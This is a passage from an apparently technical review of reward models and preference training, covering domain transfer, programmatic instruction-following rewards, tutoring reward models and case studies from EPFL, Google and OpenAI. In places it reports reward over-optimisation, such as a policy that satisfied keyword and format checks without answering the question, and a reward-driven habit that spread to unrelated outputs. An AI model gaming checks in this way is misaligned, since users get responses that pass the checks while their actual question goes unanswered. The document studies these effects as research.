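Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods like DPO specialise too much in the source domain. DPO does have larger gaps between source and target, but mostly because it does so well on the source. In the summary runs that began with examples from both domains, DPO won 68.5% of comparisons on news, the target domain, with Llama and 66.9% with OLMo, well ahead of GRPO. The target win rate is the relevant measure for a team that cares about the new domain, and the reward model's theoretical advantage didn't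 appear there.

An earlier comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), found the opposite. It trained policies with both methods on the same preference data, and PPO did better on every dataset. Only PPO improved on the starting model when trained on StackExchange pairs. On average, PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings, which may explain much of the disagreement.

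### Synthetic preferences from the target domain

Karouzos and colleagues got their best results in new domains with pseudo-labelling, which needs no human preferences from the target domain. They had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answer the target prompts, then labelled its answers as preferred and the original human answers as rejected.

Training Llama to imitate the larger model's summaries, without a reward model, raised its news win rate to 83.4%, the highest in the main comparison. GRPO with a reward model trained on the synthetic pairs reached 80.2%. If a strong model can already write good answers in the target domain, a team may gain more by imitating them than by training a reward model.

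To test whether the improvement came from the larger model's quality rather than from the news articles, the team also had that model write summaries of Reddit posts. A model trained to imitate those summaries had a news win rate of only 44.2%, so most of the benefit came from having examples in the right domain. A tenth of the synthetic news data worked as well as all of it.

The summaries also became less varied. The team sampled 16 summaries of each article and measured how much their meanings differed. The policy that imitated Reddit summaries scored 0.46, and the policies that learned from pseudo-labels without a reward model scored 0.07 or 0.08. PPO and GRPO kept more variety, at 0.22 and 0.25. Summaries of articles on food fads, a Greek island and football refereeing all began "The article discusses" and followed the same outline. This template appeared in about 10% of summaries from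 the policy trained on pseudo-labels, close to the larger model's rate, and in 0.2% of human summaries.

GPT-5-nano judged each summary separately, so repetition across articles couldn't lower the win rate. It had also preferred the larger model's answers to the human ones in 96.5% of a sample of news pairs, so part of the 83.4% win rate may reflect a preference for the larger model's style. A reward model trained on these pairs has the same problem, since every preferred answer comes from one language model and every rejected answer from a person.

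### Rewards from a program

Even a reward that makes no mistakes may not teach a policy to follow unfamiliar instructions. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) tested this with constraints that a short program can check, such as a word limit. The training rewards came from these programs rather than a learned reward model, so any failure to generalise must have come from the policy or the range of constraints.

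The usual test of instruction-following, IFEval, has 25 types of constraint, and many developers had trained on synthetic examples of the same types. A newer test, IFBench, has 58 other types, such as requiring a response to contain two statements for every question. In mid-2025, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Evidently, learning to follow the 25 types had not taught these models to follow constraints in general.

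The team then wrote 29 more types for training, separate from those in IFBench, and combined them with the IFEval types. The table shows the effect on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model. AlpacaEval 2 measures the general quality of responses.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Program checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Program checks and a general reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

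Wider training helped with unseen constraints, but the trained model still broke more than half of them. Several kinds of variety made a difference:

- **Several constraints at once.** Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints worked better than training on three or fewer, even though the test prompts never had more than three.
- **Wider ranges.** A model that had practised limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20. Practising a range that included the test values and went beyond them worked as well as practising the test range itself, and often better.
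- **Types of constraint.** Leaving out all constraints on length or keywords hurt IFEval scores most. Leaving out those on capital letters hardly mattered, so some skills do carry over from other constraints.

The course team could apply all of this without leaving statistics, by asking for explanations with varied lengths, formats and required terms.

#### Obeying the constraint and ignoring the question

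The drop in AlpacaEval 2 shows that an accurate reward can also cause over-optimisation if it covers only part of the task. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and added constraints on length, keywords and highlighting. The trained model repeated the required keywords in bold and never solved the problem. The programs checked each constraint correctly, but none checked whether the response answered the question.

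Pyatkin and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a general reward model. A response that satisfied the checks earned a bonus if the reward model scored it above a threshold, and a penalty if it didn't. General quality recovered almost completely, but most of the gain on IFBench disappeared. This run may have been shorter than the other, which could explain some of the loss. Still, the two rewards seem to conflict, probably because ordinary preference data rarely favour a stilted answer that follows an awkward rule.

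In *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) used programs to check the constraints that code can verify and a learned reward model to judge others, such as style. To train the reward model, they had a language model answer each prompt with and without a constraint, and labelled only the answer written with the constraint as satisfying it. Training with both rewards raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 61.7 to 71.7 on IFEval, and from 25.2 to 27.0 on Collie, which tests constraints absent from training.

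When Ren and colleagues removed the programs and let the reward model judge every constraint, the policy still improved on IFEval, to 67.5, and on three of the four other tests in this comparison. But its score on Collie fell to 20.1, below where it had started, and a developer who looked only at IFEval would have missed the drop.

### Reward-model accuracy and policy gains

All else being equal, a more accurate reward model usually trains a better policy. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs do about equally well at choosing the best of 1,000 responses, even when they differ in size and training data. Their held-out pairs came from the same broad source as the training pairs and the policy's prompts. Accuracy on held-out statistics pairs would be much weaker evidence of how a reward model trained on course data would affect a general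 assistant.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the score gaps, which affects how much a policy learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (2025) analyses how fast training changes the probability π(y) of a response. For a policy with a separate adjustable weight for each response, and with no KL penalty, the rate is proportional to

π(y) × {π(y) × [r(y) − V] − Σ π(y′)² × [r(y′) − V]}

where r is the reward model's score, V is the policy's average score, and the sum covers every possible response. If all the scores are close to the average, every term is small and the policy hardly changes.

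Suppose a policy gives a good answer half the time and a bad answer the other half. One reward model scores the answers 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.55 and 0.45. Both rank the pair correctly, but the policy initially learns ten times faster from the first. With a KL penalty of β = 0.5, training to completion would raise the good answer's share to 88% with the first reward model and only 55% with the second.

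A course-trained reward model could easily behave like the first on statistics answers and like the second on recipes. The policy would then improve at statistics and barely change at cooking. The team could check for this without new labels before training the policy, by sampling several answers to each unfamiliar prompt and measuring how much their scores vary.

GRPO divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in its group, so gaps of 0.1 and 1 have almost the same effect. This prevents slow learning where the reward model ranks responses correctly but gives them similar scores. It also amplifies small differences that are just noise or come from a shortcut.

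## Cases from course tutors and commercial chatbots

Universities and companies have trained models on narrow preference data, mostly to build tutors. Few ran controlled comparisons, so their projects can show whether an approach worked in one setting, but seldom why.

### Preference pairs from a university course

The hypothetical course dataset closely resembles a real one from CS-552, a natural language processing course at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. Students in CS-552 build a chatbot for the university's other courses. They collect ranked pairs of ChatGPT responses, train a model on the pairs, and then adapt it to multiple-choice questions.

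*Teaching with φ-3PO*, by Krsteski, Tashkovska and colleagues, describes a collection of more than 20,000 pairs of answers to 1,522 questions in mathematics, physics, computer science and electrical engineering. GPT-3.5 wrote all the answers. To vary their quality, the team gave it the correct solution for some answers but not others. Students rated the answers on several criteria and then overall. The team used only the overall ranking, because ratings on single criteria varied too much between students. The set is several times larger than the hypothetical one, but it is narrow in much the same ways, since one model wrote the answers and students from one class judged them.

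Menon, Quaedvlieg and colleagues (2024), in *Progress Report*, tested what a model could learn from the course pairs alone. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with DPO on 80% of about 22,000 pairs and tested its implied reward on the rest. The model ranked 99.7% of the training pairs correctly but only 56.9% of the test pairs. Its test loss was 0.88, worse than the 0.69 it would have got by giving every pair even odds. The team split the pairs at random, so if there were as few questions as Krsteski's team counted, nearly every test question also appeared in training, which makes the low score more surprising.

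Adding outside data raised accuracy on the same course test to 61.6%. Menon's team added about 42,000 pairs from Stack Exchange, along with science questions whose correct answers the team had used ChatGPT to corrupt. Some of the gain came from less overfitting. The course-only model's test accuracy fell steadily during training, so stopping earlier would have narrowed the gap. Still, neither model was good at judging answers to the course's questions, possibly in part because students labeled the data inconsistently.

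*From Questions to Calculus*, a later paper by Hueber, Kluser and colleagues, kept only one course pair per question to reduce those inconsistencies. The team added science and engineering pairs from three public collections and trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model. It correctly ranked 69.4% of the team's held-out pairs and 79.5% of the pairs in the course's evaluation set. A version that skipped an earlier round of training on science instructions scored below 50% on both.

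In one of the public collections, the model did better on physics (95%) than on climate science (78%), and better on closed questions (100%) than on chat (83%). These groups contain only 12 to 42 pairs each, but the pattern fits Hueber and colleagues' explanation that the model had trouble where preferences depend on style or on a field's particular standards. They didn't test the reward model outside science and engineering, and they recommend documentation that rules out using it in other fields.

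All three teams added outside data. Course pairs made up only about 15% of the mixture Krsteski's team used, and most of the rest came from Stack Exchange and UltraFeedback. The projects therefore provide very little evidence about how a reward model trained only on a course dataset would judge other subjects, though they reveal much about what students thought such a dataset lacked.

Preferences collected in a course can work well when the model's task is as narrow as its data. *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback* describes a university course whose teachers recorded their preferences between pieces of AI-written feedback as they graded. In a blind comparison, expert evaluators consistently preferred the feedback from a model trained on those preferences to GPT-4o's. The course used the system in two terms, with nearly 300 students in each. The model only had to write feedback, and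 the teachers who supplied the preferences also decided what counted as good feedback.

### Reward models that judge teaching

If broad preference data taught a reward model to judge any kind of response, a course team could simply download one. Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*, tested this on 482 replies by novice maths tutors, each paired with an expert teacher's improved version. Two general reward models with high scores on the first RewardBench preferred the expert's version only slightly more often than chance. The team then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on several mixtures of data:

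| Training pairs | Number | Expert's reply preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions converted into dialogues | 22,000 | 60% |
| MathDial, teachers tutoring simulated students | 3,600 | 77% |
| MRBench, tutor replies rated on eight criteria | 4,500 | 80% |
| MRBench and part of UltraFeedback | 16,700 | 80% |
| MRBench and MathDial | 8,100 | 84% |

About 12,000 general pairs from UltraFeedback made no difference. The MathDial pairs added four points, although with 482 test pairs, some of that gain could be luck. The converted solutions were the largest set but did worst, so size didn't make up for weak examples of teaching.

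The 84% score is partly due to an easy test, because novices often wrote little more than "try again". In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) built a harder test from 414 pairs of tutor replies, based on human comparisons. The *MathTutorBench* model scored 69% on it, compared with 83% on a set of novice and expert replies. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 64%, and RewardAnything, which was given a written description of good tutoring, scored 68%. Petukhova and Kochmar's own model scored 74% with only half a billion parameters.

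That was the best of many training mixtures they compared on this test, so a fresh test would probably give a lower figure. The annotators had degrees in computer science or language processing but weren't necessarily teachers. General reward models look better here than in *MathTutorBench*, but a model a sixteenth of their size, trained on the right preferences, still beat them.

### Good teaching that fails to follow instructions

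Macina and colleagues suspect that general reward models do badly because a better chat response and a better teaching response are different things. In one of their examples, a student works out the cost of mini croissants for 48 sandwiches, assumes two croissants per sandwich instead of one, and gets $64 instead of $32. The tutoring reward model gives −1.9 to a reply that sets up the final multiplication for the student and 7.7 to one that asks how many croissants each sandwich needs.

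Someone who asks a general assistant what a party will cost wants the answer, "$32". A reward model trained on tutoring pairs may well score a guiding question higher. It would then reward the wrong behaviour despite handling the subject matter correctly. This problem differs from the lack of constraints and refusals in the course data. Adding topics wouldn't solve it if every label still favoured withholding the answer.

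The criteria that tutoring projects use show how tutoring conflicts with instruction-following. *PEARL* (2026) lists eight, including accuracy, control of answer leakage, Socratic guidance and emotional support, but none covers whether the tutor did what the student asked. Petukhova and Kochmar's annotators were more flexible. They wanted tutors to avoid giving away the final answer, but ranked this below factual accuracy and finding the mistake, and preferred a full solution when hints had already failed. So even within tutoring, the right amount of help depends on the conversation.

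*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) puts the conflict into a formula. It trains a tutor on a simulated student, with the reward

share of the student's attempts that are correct − λ, if any judge rejects the teaching

where the penalty λ applies only to rejected conversations. Suppose a tutor that dictates the solution gets the student to 95%, and one that asks questions gets the student to 70%. The first earns 0.95 − λ and the second earns 0.70, so training favours questions only if λ is above 0.25. With λ at zero, the paper expects the tutor to give many answers away. Most general assistants are in roughly that position, since their training rewards an immediately helpful reply.

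Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, tried to remove the conflict by changing what the simulated student has to do. After the lesson, the student attempts a similar new problem with the tutor's messages hidden, so the tutor no longer gets any reward for dictating the solution. It isn't penalized for doing so either, and their 4-billion-parameter tutor still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations. When a judge could also veto conversations that contained errors or in which the tutor gave away the solution, the figure fell to 31%, while the student's measured gain hardly changed. They trained each version only once, but a 30-point difference is probably too large to be due to chance.

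The reward also missed the benefits of gradually withdrawing help and setting independent work, as good tutors do. Those benefits appear over several problems, but each training conversation covered only one, and the 27-billion-parameter tutor stopped assigning independent work altogether. Training for teaching can damage other skills, but doesn't have to. This tutor's accuracy at solving problems didn't change, whereas in *MathTutorBench*, a specialised tutor called SocraticLM solved 73% of school maths problems, compared with 88% for the maths model it started from.

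### How Google mixed in teaching data

Google has tried both separate and combined training for LearnLM, its family of models for education. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch et al., 2024) describes fine-tuning a finished Gemini 1.0 model on teaching conversations and related safety examples, without using a reward model. Language models playing tutor and student generated some of the conversations, and teachers helped write others.

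This narrow training did no obvious harm. The tutor matched Gemini on general tests of knowledge and mathematics. The team cautioned that the format of these tests might make the model revert to its earlier behavior and so hide a problem, so people also checked the facts in its tutoring conversations. They fully verified 93% of its factual turns, compared with 96% for Gemini with a tutoring prompt, a difference that could be due to chance.

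By December the team had switched to mixing teaching data with Gemini's general data at every later stage of training: the example conversations, the reward model and the reinforcement learning. *LearnLM* (2024) says this would let the model learn to teach without "forgetting" reasoning, factual accuracy or safety. It adds that separate fine-tuning for each application was expensive to maintain, and that general models were improving so fast that the work soon went out of date. In the earlier report, the fine-tuned model already had a much smaller advantage over Gemini 1.0 than over the previous base model.

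In the mixed data, some examples reward giving an answer and others reward withholding it. Google addressed this conflict by beginning each teaching conversation with an instruction that described the teaching it wanted, such as not revealing the answer. Raters then judged how well the responses followed that instruction. A reward model trained this way can learn to favor withholding answers when the prompt includes such an instruction, rather than in every conversation. This is ordinary instruction-following. The instructions had to be specific, because the model learned to ignore vague ones that didn't help predict the response.

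Education experts who read the conversations preferred LearnLM to the Gemini 1.5 Pro model it was based on, by an average of 13% on the report's scale. The people who had played the students showed no clear preference, and one complained that LearnLM withheld answers even when a student plainly needed them. Google changed the data, added reinforcement learning and began mixing teaching data with other data at the same time. It also compared LearnLM with other chatbots rather than with a version trained on teaching data alone. The case for mixing therefore rests more on the team's experience and reasoning than on a measured benefit. Still, Google had far more resources than any course team and had already tried training on teaching data alone.

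Varying the instruction may be the easiest part for the course team to copy. The team could use the same statistics questions to make some pairs labelled under "explain this without giving the answer" and others under "give the answer in one line". These pairs would teach a reward model to score responses according to the instruction.

### OpenAI's goblins

Google's approach assumes that a model will keep a behaviour to the prompts that call for it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how one behaviour spread beyond those prompts, so that ChatGPT began to fill its answers with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

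After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. It rose further with GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that 66.7% of the mentions came from the 2.5% of responses written for users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, whose prompt asked for playful language. The rate of mentions per response was nearly 80 times higher with that personality than without it.

The prompt alone couldn't explain this. For the same tasks, OpenAI compared responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses containing neither. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for responses with those words. Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions of goblins became more common in Nerdy responses, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the prompt.

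OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own responses as training data worsened its habit of mentioning goblins. The reward favoured a playful style, and some playful responses mentioned goblins, so the model produced more of them. Some of those responses became examples for later fine-tuning, which made the model even more likely to use the word. A small preference can grow quickly this way. Suppose 1% of responses mention a goblin, and such responses are 1.5 times as likely as others to become training examples. If each new model copies the mix it was trained on, the share reaches about 7% after five rounds, even if nobody rewards goblins again.

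The evidence for the spread is good but not conclusive. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found many creature words in its fine-tuning data. OpenAI didn't report training two otherwise identical models with and without the Nerdy reward, which would have separated the reward's effect from that of other changes. It also doesn't say whether the reward came from a model trained on preference pairs.

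A narrow reward can evidently change behaviour far outside its own setting, but this doesn't show that it can judge responses there. The Nerdy reward made ChatGPT mention goblins, but it didn't make ChatGPT better at following instructions about tax or cookery. If a course team reused its tutor's conversations to train a general assistant, the tutor's habit of answering a question with another question could spread to other subjects in the same way, but this wouldn't be evidence of a general reward model.

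Users and employees noticed the goblin references, which standard tests had missed. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction also covered raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, and allowed them only when they were clearly relevant to the request.

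## Methods for making a narrow dataset transfer

The student teams at EPFL added preference pairs from other sources to their narrow course data. Other researchers have tried to improve transfer using only the pairs they already had, by changing how they train the reward model or what input they give it. Each method is based on an assumption about why transfer fails, so its results are also evidence about that cause.

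### Making two domains look alike

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, the source of the odd-one-out test with foods, proposes DIAL. DIAL assumes that a reward model fails in a new domain because it represents the new responses differently, so the boundary it learned between good and bad answers falls in the wrong place. The method needs labelled pairs from a source domain and unlabelled prompts and responses from the target domain.

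The reward model has two heads. The usual scoring head learns from the source pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The second head, a small network called the critic, learns to give source responses higher outputs than target responses. The difference between its average outputs on the two sets estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Training also adjusts the underlying language model to reduce this distance until the critic can hardly distinguish source responses from target responses.

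The paper supports this with a bound. If K limits how fast the score can change as its input changes, and W is the Wasserstein distance, then

target error ≤ source error + ½ × K × W

The experiments used a small base model, Gemma 2B, in four settings. The first three rows below give pairwise accuracy, and the last gives the rank correlation with human scores.

| Source and target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
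|---|---|---|---|
| English Reddit answers, then Korean, Thai and Chinese translations | 62.1% | 66.1% | 66% |
| Tidied Reddit answers, then the originals | 67.1% | 70.3% | 73% |
| Ten labelled safety pairs, then the full safety set | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Fragments of student arguments, then whole essays | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

DIAL closed the whole gap for translations, about half in the next two settings, and about a seventh for essays. Translating or tidying an answer changes its form but hardly changes what makes it good. Judging an essay also involves qualities that a fragment doesn't have, such as how the argument fits together. On the essays, a simpler method that kept training the base model to predict the preferred source answers did as well as DIAL.

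DIAL can also treat a policy's own new responses as the target domain. One experiment used DIAL to update the reward model after every round of reinforcement learning, on prompts that were either harmful or only looked harmful. The policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. This may be the most useful version of DIAL for a team with narrow data, because over-optimisation comes largely from responses unlike the training pairs.

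The method's weakness is that the critic compares domains without knowing which answers are good. The paper acknowledges that a model could align fruit with vegetables in the food test and still learn the rule "not fruit". The hypothetical course data would probably cause a worse problem. Compliance with constraints never varies in the statistics answers, but it would vary in the target responses. The critic could therefore use compliance to tell the domains apart, and shrinking the distance between domains would push the language model to discard the feature that the reward model needs.

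Having several source domains would help, and *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (Jia, 2024) presents a method for that case. The method trains a policy on each domain using a shared reward model, then adjusts the reward model so that each policy agrees with its domain's preferences. It beat the alternatives across 22 held-out distributions. But it needs preference pairs from several domains and example answers from the new domain, so a team with data from a single course couldn't use it.

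### Staying close to the pretrained model

Unlike DIAL, which is designed to change the base model's representations, ANCHOR is a penalty meant to preserve them. Le and colleagues devised it after seeing how badly reward models transferred between helpfulness datasets. They assumed that pretraining already supplies features that work across domains, and that fine-tuning on one dataset distorts them. Hong's team gave a similar explanation for why English preference data transferred so well to other languages.

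During training, a frozen copy of the pretrained model reads the same responses, and the loss becomes

preference loss + λ × (average squared distance between the two models' vectors for the response)

The vectors come from the final layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The weakest of the three strengths tested worked best. Training took about 14% longer, but the finished reward model runs at its usual speed.

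Le and colleagues compared ANCHOR with three other ways of training a strong model on a weak model's labels. ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons on familiar and unfamiliar data. The largest gain came on the hardest transfer, from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, where the Llama reward model beat its weak teacher by 8.2 points with ANCHOR's penalty and by 1.5 without it. On the same transfer, however, the Qwen model finished 2.6 points below its teacher with the penalty, slightly worse than without it. Changing the strength of the penalty or the layer it applied to did not fix this.

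Across all the transfers, ANCHOR narrowed the average gap to a model trained on the target's own pairs from 6.4 points to 5.5. If distorted features were the main cause of poor transfer, protecting those features should have closed more of the gap. The penalty may also be too crude, since it discourages useful changes along with harmful ones.

Simpler precautions gave part of the benefit. For the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, stopping training early raised its lead over the teacher on Anthropic Helpful from 1.5 points to 3.8. Penalising changes to the model's parameters, rather than to its vectors, raised it to 4.2 and beat ANCHOR on UltraFeedback, 9.0 points to 7.9. These tests all used weak labels, so they don't show how much these precautions would help a team with carefully labelled pairs.

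### Giving less weight to shortcuts

A reward model can have excellent features and still rely on the wrong ones. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, try to detect this while the model is training. For each preferred response, they prepare edited versions that keep the content but remove headings and bullet points, cut repetition or tone down confident phrasing. If such an edit greatly changes the preferred response's lead over the rejected one, the reward model is probably relying on presentation, and the pair gets less weight:

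weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

Sensitivity is the average change in the lead, plus an extra penalty if the edit makes the rejected response win. If a preferred response leads by 1.5 and its lead falls to 0.9 when a rule strips the headings, the sensitivity is 0.6, so the pair counts for 0.4 of its normal weight. The weights change throughout training because the model's reliance on shortcuts changes. Measuring sensitivities once, before training, lowered the average RM-Bench score from 69.0 to 66.4, while updating them throughout training raised it to 73.1.

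DynaCF was tested on Qwen3 reward models trained only on HelpSteer3. On the hard pairs in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more impressive style, it raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% with the 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% with the 8-billion-parameter one. Both models improved, but the smaller one, whose preference for style had put it below chance, only reached the accuracy of random guessing. On RewardBench 2, the larger model's safety score rose by 2.9 points but its overall score rose by only 0.1, so its other scores must have fallen slightly on average.

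One possible reason is that the editing rules don't depend on the prompt. If a user asks for a numbered list, removing the numbers makes the response worse, and a good reward model should lower its score. DynaCF would treat that drop as a sign of a shortcut and give less weight to a pair that teaches instruction-following.

DynaCF also needs some pairs that don't depend on the shortcut, so it can shift weight towards them. In the linear example, all the course pairs have the same feature difference, so they would get the same weight and the fit would not change. Adding shortened versions of the correct answers as new training pairs would work better there. Liu and colleagues found that training on edited pairs slightly reduced the benefit on HelpSteer3, but that dataset already contains many pairs in which the shorter answer wins.

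### Stating the criterion in words

An ordinary (scalar) reward model, which outputs a single number, has to infer from its labels what the annotators valued. A language model judge can instead be given the criterion in its prompt. The preference data then only have to teach it to apply a stated criterion well, because the base model supplies the knowledge of what "under 50 words" or "suitable for a child" means.

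*RewardAnything* trains a judge for this purpose. Given a written principle, a prompt and several responses, the judge generates reasoning, then a score for each response and a ranking. The team wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style. It used 150 of them to build about 4,000 training examples, equivalent to 173,000 pairs, and kept the other 50 for a benchmark called RABench. Four large language models ranked the responses, and the team kept the judgments on which the models largely agreed. It then trained the judge with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching those rankings and penalizing it more heavily for mixing up responses of very different quality.

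The method's base model is Qwen3-8B, which is also one of the two that the DynaCF team used, so their results on RM-Bench are roughly comparable:

| Judge built on Qwen3-8B | Easy pairs | Normal pairs | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, trained on HelpSteer3 | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 72.2% |
| The same with DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% | 74.2% |
| No preference training, given a principle | 76.4% | 74.3% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
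| RewardAnything | 89.4% | 85.3% | 84.4% | 86.4% |

Qwen3-8B, given a written criterion and no preference training, did better on average than the scalar reward model trained on HelpSteer3's tens of thousands of human-labelled pairs. It was much worse on the easy pairs, where the better response also has the better style, and about 25 points better on the hard ones. This is good evidence that a written criterion can replace some preference data. But the comparison favours this criterion, because it put accuracy above length and presentation, which is what the hard pairs test. A developer who didn't know about the bias towards length and presentation might not think to mention it.

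On RABench, training raised accuracy from 71.3% to 81.9%, close to GPT-4.1's 82.5%. GPT-4.1 was one of the four models whose agreement set the correct answers, though human checkers also approved each ranking. A version trained and tested without principles scored 67.4%, a drop that was almost inevitable because the right ranking depends on a principle this version never saw. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is more informative. Fine-tuning on the same examples without reinforcement learning reduced accuracy to 62.3%, well below the untrained model, so training a judge badly can evidently damage the ability the method relies on.

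RewardAnything also worked as the only source of rewards for training a policy. The team used one written principle and 2,000 safety prompts to train Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests gently and to stop refusing harmless ones. The resulting policy wrongly refused slightly fewer safe prompts than one trained the same way with a Skywork reward model, and GPT-4.1 judged its responses better written.

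#### The same data, with and without reasoning

Those results come from different training sets, but Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, trained several kinds of reward model on the same data and the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base. Their own model, LatentRM, combines both approaches. It writes a rubric for the prompt and assesses each response against it, then a scoring head uses the model's internal state to produce the final scores. Training favours the written assessments that make the annotators' ranking most probable.

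The first column below gives the Kendall correlation with the correct ranking on familiar data. The other columns give accuracy on RM-Bench and on PPE's checkable prompts, with PPE's IFEval constraints in the last column.

| Reward model | Familiar data | RM-Bench | PPE average | PPE constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.673 | 75.7% | 65.8% | 64.1% |
| Judge with no preference training | 0.497 | 77.8% | 67.2% | 53.2% |
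| Judge trained on the data | 0.588 | 81.3% | 64.0% | 52.3% |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8% | 72.1% | 55.4% |

The scalar model fitted familiar data better than the trained judge but did worse on RM-Bench. LatentRM had the best average on both benchmarks. On explicit constraints, though, the scalar model led by almost nine points, and the judges were barely better than guessing. Judges should have done best on these constraints if they could simply draw on the base model's ability to follow instructions.

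They may have failed because following a constraint and checking one are different skills. Checking often means counting words or searching for a forbidden letter in a finished text, which language models do unreliably. The judges also read several responses at once, while the scalar model scored each separately, and the team trained each model only once. A rubric that the model writes for itself may also miss some constraints. A fixed checklist, like the one that helped GLM-4.6 in IF-RewardBench, avoids that problem. For constraints that code can check, a short program is more reliable than any of these models.

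LatentRM's advantage carried over to policy training. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy trained with LatentRM won 58.5% of comparisons against the policy trained with the scalar model, and 56.9% against the starting model. The starting model therefore did slightly better against the LatentRM policy than the scalar-trained policy did. The test prompts came from the same datasets as the training data, so this did not test new domains.

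Zhou and Li found that scalar models best combined accuracy with consistency on RMGAP, while generative models did especially badly on creative writing. This is another reason for caution, because RMGAP's prompts describe the desired style, which should suit a judge that reads instructions.

#### Judging without reasoning

Part of the judges' advantage may come from their output format. In a preliminary test for *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) used the same general preference data to train a scalar model and a judge that answered only "A" or "B". The scalar model did better on familiar pairs, but the judge did better on RewardBench, even though it wrote no reasoning. They suggest that fitting scores directly makes a model more prone to overfitting.

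GRAM adds two steps to such a judge. The model first learns to write pairs of responses to each prompt, without labels saying which is better. It then learns from preference labels softened so that the target is 90% confidence in the preferred response instead of certainty. For a single pair, the loss becomes

−log P(preferred response wins) + 0.1 × (score gap)

This loss is lowest when the gap is about 2.2, so widening the gap further does not reduce it. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training has no such limit, so it can widen gaps needlessly, as Verhoeven's team observed. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the base, GRAM scored 11.0 points higher on RewardBench than the scalar model and 5.1 points higher than the plain judge. Just over half of the 11.0-point improvement therefore came from changing the output format.

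#### Looking up the facts

Reasoning can't make up for a judge's ignorance of the relevant facts. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) let a 7-billion-parameter judge search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature before choosing between two long answers. They built 27,000 training pairs without human labels by having a language model answer each question with and without a reference document, then treating the answer written with the document as the better one.

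This dataset is narrow in both task type and labelling criterion. The judge trained on its 27,000 pairs scored 91.3% on new pairs of the same kind and 78.5% on two general benchmarks. Its general score was slightly higher than that of a reasoning judge trained on 420,000 pairs (78.1%) and much higher than those of two others trained on 72,000 and 100,000 pairs (70.5% and 73.4%). Most of the judge's general ability may have come from the base model, but Hu and colleagues don't report the base model's scores on the general benchmarks before this training.

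The trained judge may have reached 91.3% by learning what answers written from a document tend to look like, as well as how to check them. Claude Opus 4.1 with search tools scored only 63% on the same pairs. Another reasoning judge, trained further on the same 27,000 pairs but without search, improved from 54% to 68%, so neither the data nor reasoning was enough alone.

None of these experiments trained a scalar model and a reasoning judge on the same single domain. Lee's team used a mixture of general, mathematical, scientific, coding and safety data, and GRAM's data were broader still. It is therefore plausible, but untested, that a reasoning judge would help with a dataset as narrow as the course's.

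### A method or a few hundred pairs

A team with limited time may have to choose between implementing one of these methods and labelling some pairs from domains missing from its dataset. None of the papers directly compares the two options using a few hundred pairs, but several results are relevant.

A small number of labels can be enough when the base model already has the right features. Ten labelled pairs gave 84.5% accuracy on DIAL's safety data, where the contrast between good and bad answers was clear. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) learns a set of features from many people's preferences, then uses a few dozen ranked pairs from a new person to estimate how much weight that person gives to each feature. This adapts the reward model to a new rater rather than a new subject, but the same reasoning applies wherever the features exist and only their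 weights need to be estimated.

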